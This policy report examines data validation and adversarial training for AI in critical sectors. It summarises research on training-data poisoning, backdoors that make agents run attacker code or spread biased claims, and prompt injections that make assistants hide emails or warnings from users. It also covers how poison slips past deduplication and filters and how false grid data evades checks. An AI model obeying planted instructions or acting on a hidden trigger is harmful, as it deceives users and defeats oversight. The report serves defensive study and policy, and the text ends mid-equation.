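# Data Validation and Adversarial Training Requirements for AI Systems in National Cybersecurity Policy

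## What does cyber hygiene mean for an AI system?

Cyber hygiene is the routine security work that governments, insurers and customers expect of every organisation. It consists mainly of patching software, controlling who has access to what, and keeping backups. These tasks are simple but work only if people keep doing them, which is why they are compared to washing hands. Cyber hygiene matters most in critical sectors, such as electricity, water, health, finance and transport, where disruption would endanger the public.

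Organisations in these sectors now run AI systems alongside their other software. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) lists load balancing on power grids as an everyday use of AI, along with insurance pricing and restaurant orders. It is an early draft of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

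Proposals for securing AI systems often include two safeguards, data validation and adversarial training. Data validation means checking that the data a system learns from and acts on is what it should be. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Neither is a standard part of ordinary cyber hygiene, because both address the way AI systems acquire their behavior.

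### What ordinary hygiene leaves open

Programmers write the rules of conventional software in code. Cyber hygiene protects that code, the machines that run it and the accounts that can change it. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor fixes the code and ships a patch.

A machine-learning model gets its rules from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the rules without stealing a password or touching the code. A model trained on untampered data can still give a badly wrong answer to an input that an attacker has carefully chosen, even on a fully patched server.

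AI systems are also harder to repair. Megas and colleagues describe AI's behaviour as more opaque and less predictable than that of other computer systems. They add that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

Detection has similar gaps. NIST published the findings of a workshop on handling AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss a change in a model's behaviour or malicious instructions in its input. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the agency's conclusion that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" in an AI incident.

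Hygiene is still necessary, because an attacker who can log in to the training server does not need subtle methods. Megas and colleagues assume that their readers already have a cybersecurity programme. Similarly, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use the term "conventional cybersecurity" for everything that is not specific to AI, and leave it to other standards, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), their draft European standard on the security of AI systems.

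The exact boundary is less clear. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft by Megas and colleagues, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* lists a request to explain the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" among the recurring themes.

### A load-forecasting model, from records to live use

An electricity utility, for example, might use an AI model to forecast load, the amount of power its customers will draw over the coming hours or days. It uses the forecast to decide how much power to generate or buy. If the forecast is too low, the utility may run short, and if it is too high, the utility pays for generating capacity it doesn't use. Its operational technology, the computers that control turbines, switches and other physical equipment, carries out plans based on the forecast.

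According to *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), such models typically learn from past load, weather, and time indicators such as the hour or season. The model is a function f(X; θ), where X is these inputs and θ is the model's parameters. Training finds the θ that minimizes the total error, the sum of |f(X; θ) − L| over all past records, where L is the load that followed. θ then stays fixed until the utility retrains the model.

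| Stage | What the utility does | Where an attacker could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers meter readings, calendar data and weather records, some of them from outside suppliers | False or altered records |
| Training | Fits θ to the records, or buys a model that a supplier has already trained | Bad records that survived collection; a supplier's model with something hidden in it |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the model to its own region with a smaller, newer set of records | False records in the new set; hidden behaviour that survives the adjustment |
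| Testing | Measures the error on records that it held back from training | Held-back records with the same corruption as the rest |
| Live operation | Feeds in recent load and the latest weather forecast, and acts on the result | Crafted inputs |
| Retraining | Adds the latest records to the archive and trains again | Live data from a compromised source, now serving as training data |

An attacker can target a model's input data, X, or its trained parameters, θ. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) both concentrate on X, on the grounds that operators usually keep the trained model safe but have to get weather forecasts from outside. The model is trained on historical weather records but uses forecasts in live operation. A utility could therefore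 find nothing wrong in its whole archive and still not know whether the forecasts its model uses every day are sound.

The assumption that θ is safe is questionable. Securing the file that holds θ is ordinary hygiene and will stop someone from stealing or damaging it, but it doesn't protect against someone who tampered with the records before the utility computed θ from them.

### The attacks and their names

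The standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Five of its terms matter most for data validation and adversarial training.

*Data poisoning* means altering the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves. For example, someone who inflated a season of meter readings would teach a utility's model to expect too much demand. The attacker needs access to the records or to whoever supplies them, but not to the model.

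*Model poisoning* means tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. If the utility buys a general forecasting model and fine-tunes it, the utility inherits any tampering by the supplier or an intruder there, even if its own records are clean.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can introduce it through poisoned data or a poisoned model. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes an attack on forecasting models in which the attacker inserts a trigger into stretches of the training history and replaces the values that follow with a chosen pattern. The attacker wants the model to forecast normally on clean inputs, so an accuracy test on records without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

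An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. The attack does not change the model itself. In the load-forecasting case, the attacker looks for altered weather data X′ that minimizes γ·f(X′; θ), with γ = 1 to push the forecast down and γ = −1 to push it up.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a language model that reads it may follow them. If the utility added an assistant to summarise weather bulletins and maintenance reports for the control room, an attacker could plant a line in a bulletin telling it to leave out a storm warning. The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker hide database commands in ordinary data.

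Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks along five dimensions. The first is whether the system is predictive, like the load model, or generative, like the assistant. The second is the stage at which the attack takes place. The third is the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or, with generative systems, get around restrictions on use. The fourth is the attacker's capabilities, such as control of training data or permission to send queries. A backdoor planted through data is unusual in needing two capabilities, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in training and later present it in a live input. The fifth is the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from everything about the model (a "white-box" attacker) to little or nothing about its inner workings (a "black-box" attacker).

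A *threat model* states what security specialists assume an attacker knows, controls and wants. Claims of security mean little without one. A load model might withstand a stranger who can only send queries but fail against a contractor who has a copy of its parameters, θ. If legislators require "resistance to adversarial attack" without specifying a threat model, nobody can test whether a system complies.

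Even standards bodies define data poisoning differently. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to training data. CEN/CENELEC extend it to data that a system consults while running, so a doctored document in the assistant's library would count. The narrower definition is more useful for writing rules because the two kinds of tampering happen at different times, often under different companies' oversight, and require different checks.

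### Validation, training and testing

*Data validation* means checking data for origin, integrity, format and content. For the utility, this means checking whether the readings came from its own meters, whether anyone has since changed the file, whether the units are right and the hours complete, and whether a load of zero on a January evening is believable. The first two checks depend on *provenance*, the record of where data came from and who has changed it.

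*Validation data*, unlike data validation, is a set of examples that machine learning developers use to evaluate a trained model and tune its settings. CEN/CENELEC use the phrase in this sense, which they take from European law. A utility can have an excellent validation set without having validated any of its data. If the validation set and the training data come from the same poisoned archive, the model may score well because it has learned the same false information.

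"Testing data" is also ambiguous. CEN/CENELEC uses the term for data for an independent evaluation before release, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use "testing data control" to mean an attacker's control over the inputs of a deployed model. A duty to protect testing data would therefore cover either an evaluation file or a live input such as a weather feed, depending on which definition applies.

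The second pair is *adversarial training* and *adversarial testing*. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while the model is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. For the load model, they would distort the weather inputs, keep the true load as the correct answer, and adjust θ accordingly. Adversarial testing means attacking a finished system to measure its resistance, without changing θ. One common measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs a model still handles correctly under a specified attack. The CEN/CENELEC draft separates the two activities, covering protective measures in one clause and adversarial testing in another.

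Other texts use "adversarial training" more loosely. Megas and colleagues use "adversarial training and simulation" for exercises in which security staff practise on realistic scenarios. Such exercises are useful, but they don't change any model. Megas's colleagues at NIST report that AI and security specialists use different terminology, and that participants in working sessions complained that they had no common taxonomy. This ambiguity is more serious in a statute than in a workshop, because a company could meet a duty of "adversarial training" with an annual staff drill.

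### The forms a requirement can take

Guidance is the lightest form, in which a public body describes good practice that nobody has to follow. Vassilev and colleagues state that their document has no force of law. Even so, Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat NIST's draft profile as the benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

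A technical standard is more exact. Committees of specialists set out measures, tests and documents in enough detail for an engineer to follow and an auditor to check. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Europe has a halfway arrangement called the *harmonised standard*. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites such a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law it supports.

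Government departments and utilities can set procurement conditions, refusing to buy from suppliers that do not meet them. These conditions reach firms that no regulator supervises, but suppliers that do not want the contract can ignore them. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises buyers to consider requiring certificates that data and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate does not rule out compromised data that has not yet been identified.

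Sector regulation adds duties for companies that an authority already oversees, such as grid operators or banks. The regulator knows the industry and the harm a failure would cause. But a developer that sells the same model to a hospital and a power company may face two sets of rules.

A general law covers many sectors. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which applies its main safety requirements only to uses it labels *high-risk*. Such laws may require a *conformity assessment*, in which the company or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. Because a general law must apply to both medical scanners and load forecasts, its wording tends to be broad, and standards supply the detail.

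These forms are easy to combine, but deciding whom to regulate may be harder. European law distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In the load example, the provider might be a software firm and the deployer the utility, with a weather service supplying data to both. Only a party that trains the model can apply adversarial training. The utility may never see the original training data, and the software firm may never see the live feed, so neither can validate everything. Each duty also costs money, and if a regulator cannot check compliance, the duty may produce certificates but do little for security. Governments therefore have to decide which safeguards to require, from whom, and in what form.

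## What can attackers do with corrupted data and crafted inputs?

Most of the evidence on poisoning, backdoors and crafted inputs comes from laboratories, where researchers choose the model, the data and the attack. It is good evidence of what is possible but much weaker evidence of what attackers of power grids or hospitals do. There is little public record of real incidents.

### A few hundred documents

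A large language model first learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the tokens, such as 0.1%. That would make bigger models safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more of it.

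Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption is wrong, at least for simple backdoors. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant noticeably garbled output.

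The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, yet the attack worked almost equally well on both. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents matters more than their tiny share of the training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the tokens, that would take about 7,000 documents of average length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, but in the experiment 250 were enough for both. As developers gather text from more places, an attacker has more places to hide the same 250 documents. The result also undermines rules that exempt even a small percentage of training data from checks.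 If a regulator let developers leave 0.01% unchecked, the unchecked data for the 13-billion-parameter model could contain about 15,000 poisoned documents, roughly sixty times the number that worked.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When they raised the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

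The percentage of poisoned data is still the right measure for cruder attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes this damage with the formula Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted constants. An ordinary quality test reveals this general damage but not a backdoor.

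The work by Souly and colleagues has clear limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice, and an attacker would seldom gain much from it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

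### Backdoors with more serious effects

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run any code on the user's machine. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The study also included the later training, all of which used clean data.

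The backdoor survived, and in one version its trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's normal work. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong.

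However, 0.1% of the text in this experiment meant about 500,000 documents, not 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. That comparison rests on single training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it suggests that 250 documents are enough for simple behaviours in raw models and that an attacker who wants something more useful needs far more. The harmful behaviour may be harder to teach, or the later training may remove part of it.

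Poisoned training data can also make a model spread slanted or false claims without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rates were much closer, at 54.0% and 51.3%, but the smallest model kept more of its bias.

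Hu and colleagues found the opposite, as their backdoor was strongest in the largest model. Learning a hidden command is very different from learning a general preference, and both teams worked with models much smaller than those on the market. It would be rash to extend either trend to a leading model.

An example from medicine is closer to the concerns of critical sectors. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores to choose a model could buy a poisoned one.

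### Getting poison into the data

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it there first.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of files, so the material at an address can change after someone has checked it. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker to exploit this. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives their figure as about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images from a public set of some 400 million with captions. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team also argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. These estimates cover how much material an attacker could change and don't show what a model would have learned from it.

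Graf and colleagues looked at the wider web, and in particular at public comment sections. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, swapped the existing comments for planted ones, and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. They then multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
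- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. That is a lot for a person but not for automated software. The 0.13% figure is based on one openly published set of filters, and the leading developers may use stricter ones. It may also be too high because some sites have protections against automated posting that the archive doesn't show.

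Attacks through web data mainly threaten language models, since a load-forecasting model learns from the records of the utility and its suppliers. Utilities and hospitals are more exposed when they let a language model consult a library of documents as it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question misled such a system more than 90% of the time. This attack works without retraining the model, and it isn't data poisoning under NIST's narrower definition.

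### Altered images and road signs

Researchers have studied crafted inputs most closely in image recognition. An extreme case is the one-pixel attack, in which the attacker looks for a change to a single pixel that changes the model's output. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2017. In some of them, altering one pixel changed a medical diagnosis, the reading of a traffic sign or the result of a face-recognition check.

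These results are better evidence of how models work than of the danger to a hospital. Morshed and colleagues criticise the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks, and they note that the weakness is greatest in low-resolution images, where each pixel carries more weight. Medical scans are usually much larger. The attacker also has to change the image file somewhere between the scanner and the model. Someone who can do that is probably already inside the hospital's network and could do plenty of damage without altering any images.

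Anyone can alter an object in a public place. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier then misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car, which shows that crafted inputs can still work as distance and angle change. But the team tested a research classifier on its own, and a driving system does not act on single frames, so the result doesn't show that a car on sale would have driven through the junction.

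### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can carry out an indirect prompt injection by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in an email. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or to be physically present.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and British and US government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

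Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant, and Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

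Those models are now about a year old. Three other sources help show how the rates have changed and how much they depend on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of especially strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for models from summer 2026, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's own tests.

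| Model | Success rate of attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of all attempts in the competition | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
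| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% on average in OpenAI's tests | TechRepublic |

The two single-attempt rates for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of nine. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, while the benchmark used only strong attacks. A rate of "under 1%" therefore means little unless the developer also reports who attacked and how.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If attempts were independent, an attack that worked with probability p would succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Even so, someone who saw only the single-attempt figure would badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do. Developers don't always publish rates for repeated attempts.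 When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures for an earlier generation of models, only one included them.

These figures do not measure the chance of a breach at a real organisation. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending an email would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an agent in a busy office may read thousands of outside messages a day, and even a rate of 0.2% is worrying at that volume.

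The best models are getting harder to attack. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security cites, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticized the developer for putting this under a reassuring headline.

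### What has happened outside the laboratory

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates controlled experiments from observations of real products, confirmed attacks and hypotheses. This separation is useful because a series of successful experiments can easily be mistaken for an attack campaign. Matsuoka found no case in the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 in which someone had planted a dormant backdoor in widely used agents, triggered it and caused large-scale destruction. Parts of that sequence have occurred separately, including self-spreading software packages and agents that crossed the boundaries set for them.

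Incident databases give a rough idea of how common these attacks are. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 cases from May to November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs such as invented facts for 36 (27%), and the supply chain for seven (5%). The other nine cases were spread over six categories, including poisoning, adversarial inputs, privacy and bias. Poisoning and adversarial inputs therefore made up at most 7% of the incidents, though a tampered model from a supplier would count under supply chain. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper elsewhere gives a different period for the sample and a different ranking of causes.

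A sceptic would expect this, because attackers of critical sectors don't need poisoned data while stolen passwords and unpatched software still work. In 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline with a stolen password for an old remote-access account, and the company shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days. In 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to get into Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the US health system. Across all sectors, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in through abused credentials in 22% of breaches and through software vulnerabilities in 20%. A stolen password also gives an attacker results immediately. Poisoned data has to get into the training set and its effects have to survive later training, and then the attacker may have to wait months for someone to deploy the model. This makes poisoning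 a poor choice for a criminal who wants a quick ransom, although a hostile state might be more patient.

The record mostly supports the sceptic on poisoning and altered images. It provides much less evidence about prompt injection, because Huwyler classes it as misuse, together with deepfakes and disinformation, and does not report how many of the 81 cases involved it. The 61% figure is therefore not evidence about prompt injection in either direction.

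People report only the attacks they notice, and attackers design backdoors to go unnoticed. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built passed ordinary tests. A utility with a tampered load model would see some bad forecasts, but it already gets those when the weather is unexpected, so it might not suspect tampering. The low number of reported attacks is therefore decent evidence that poisoning has not yet caused obvious disasters, but poor evidence of how often anyone has tried it.

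Ordinary and AI-specific attacks can also overlap. An intruder can use a stolen password to change training records. Breach statistics would correctly list the stolen password as the way in, but changing it would not repair a model trained on the altered records. Good control over accounts and suppliers probably removes most of the risk for a load-forecasting model that learns only from the utility's own records. It does much less for an agent that reads email from strangers, because an attacker can reach the agent without logging in.

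## What does data validation catch, and what does it miss?

Changing a password cannot repair altered training records, so someone has to check the data itself. The fullest official list of ways to do this is in guidance that the NSA issued in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice for organisations that run AI systems, including operators of critical infrastructure.

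Much of the list is standard security practice applied to datasets, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion. The rest is data validation. Checks on origin and integrity are reliable and take little effort, but they don't establish whether the content is true. Checks on content are much weaker, especially against an attacker who writes fluently.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

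The NSA and its partners recommend keeping provenance records such as the utility's in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history. Such a record seldom stops an attack by itself and is most useful afterwards. If a supplier turns out to have had an intruder since March, the utility can remove everything that supplier has sent since then and retrain. Without the record, it would have to distrust the whole archive.

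A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a different hash, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If a utility keeps the hash of its archive out of an intruder's reach, it can recompute the hash before each training run and compare the two to see whether the archive has changed.

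A digital signature also identifies who signed the data. The owner signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this owner signed exactly this file. The allied agencies want the original data signed, and each revision signed by the person who made it. If a database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

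These measures work well against someone who edits records in storage or on the way to the utility. They also work when an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the files that a public list of addresses still points to. If the curator of the list publishes a hash of every file, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. The developer will lose some good data, since a picture that the site owner has only resized won't match either.

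A valid signature proves that data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was accurate at the time. If a tampered meter reports twice the real load, the utility will sign and preserve the false reading.

Wikipedia has a similar problem. It publishes snapshots of its text twice a month, at known times, so an attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot and have the vandalised version saved before anyone corrects it. The snapshot's hash would still be valid. The NSA and its partners suggest saving pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. They concede that a subtle edit may look fine to a human reviewer and still affect a model.

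Pages crawled from the open web have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards true information that only one site has published. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now. A utility can follow that advice when it trains a forecasting model, but the developer of a general language model would find it very hard.

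### Why meter readings are easier to check than web pages

Format and range checks catch crude tampering and, probably far more often, honest mistakes. One example in the allied guidance is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A model trained on miles would keep producing confident answers from distances in the wrong unit.

A utility can also check its data against the physical system it describes. The readings from all the homes on a line, plus losses, should roughly equal the power the substation sent out. Load should rise on a cold evening in a town with electric heating. To pass these checks, an attacker has to alter several sources consistently.

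An attacker can sometimes design false data to pass validation. Electricity grid operators, for example, estimate the state of their network from more measurements than they need and look for readings that don't fit. In the simplest version, z = Hx + e, where z is the list of measurements, x is the true state of the network, H describes how the network is connected and e is ordinary error. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits best and investigates if the mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖ is too large. In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows H can add Hc to the measurements, for any c. The estimate then moves by c but the mismatch stays the same, so the check does not detect the change. The attack is difficult because it requires detailed knowledge of the grid and control of enough meters.

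Data validation can also miss slow tampering. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to look at first, but it would be a poor security rule. A change of units is abrupt but not malicious, and an attacker who raised readings by 0.1% a week would inflate them by about 5% in a year without causing a suspicious jump.

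| | Sensor data in a utility | Text from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Known devices and a few suppliers | Millions of sites, mostly run by strangers |
| Original to compare with | The device's own signed reading | Usually none |
| Ways to test the content | Physical limits, energy balance, neighbouring meters | Language, style, repetition |
| What still gets through | Consistent false readings, slow changes, a dishonest supplier | Fluent false claims, triggers made of ordinary words |

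### Duplicates, outliers and bad content

Developers of language models remove copies and near-copies of documents, mainly to improve quality. This deduplication also stops an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times, but it does little against one who varies the text.

There is now some evidence from real poison on how well deduplication works. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI have built to interfere with the collection of training data. One, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Others, known as tarpits, trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The study found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. One home-made tarpit had reused a small pool of pages, so deduplication reduced its 179 captures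 to 55 distinct documents. The other two sources produced fresh text, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures. Graf and colleagues likewise found that deduplication made no difference to the comments they planted.

Quality filters come next. Some are simple rules about punctuation, symbols and word length, and others are classifiers trained to recognise good writing. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public filtering pipelines and ran the poisoned data through them. The filters did little to stop Poison Fountain's code, which passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers found faults such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the poisoned code they audited. Filtering hardly changed that share, which was 65.2% among the documents that passed.

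One pipeline let through 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, another 13.0% and the third only 0.1%. The last figure is not reassuring, because the same pipeline kept just 0.2% of genuine technical documentation. Most of the poisoned text broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, which manuals full of numbers and symbols often break too. No pipeline removed any of the poisoned text for being false. Formatting also had a large effect. In a tarpit that the researchers rebuilt, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate in one pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

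The researchers did not train a model on this material, so they don't know how much harm it would do. The leading developers also have private filters that may be better. But the researchers also ran three published poisoning attacks, all of which had worked on models in earlier research, through the same pipelines. The poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

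Another kind of filter looks for outliers, on the assumption that poisoned text will seem odd. It usually measures perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on three sets of fine-tuning examples, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean ones. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one set and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of all examples at random would have caught more. The filter failed because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. A developer who knew this could flag unusually predictable text instead, but an attacker who knew about that change could make the poisoned text less predictable.

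More elaborate detectors did not do much better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, because these read like ordinary exercises.

Only software can read a billion documents, but the six language models that Zhang and colleagues tested as reviewers agreed with human reviewers much less than the humans agreed with each other. Given the same instructions as the humans, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Stronger models may well do better, particularly on code, where a reviewer can run the program to see whether it works.

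Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed cruder poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce gibberish. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, presumably because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

In line with these results, the NSA and its partners call filtering web-scale data a best-effort endeavour and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods. They would like developers to describe their filters and supply test results.

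### What a random sample can find

Inspectors could also read a random sample of the training data. Suppose that k of N documents contain poison and that the inspectors read n documents. Each one they draw is clean with probability 1 − k/N, so their chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

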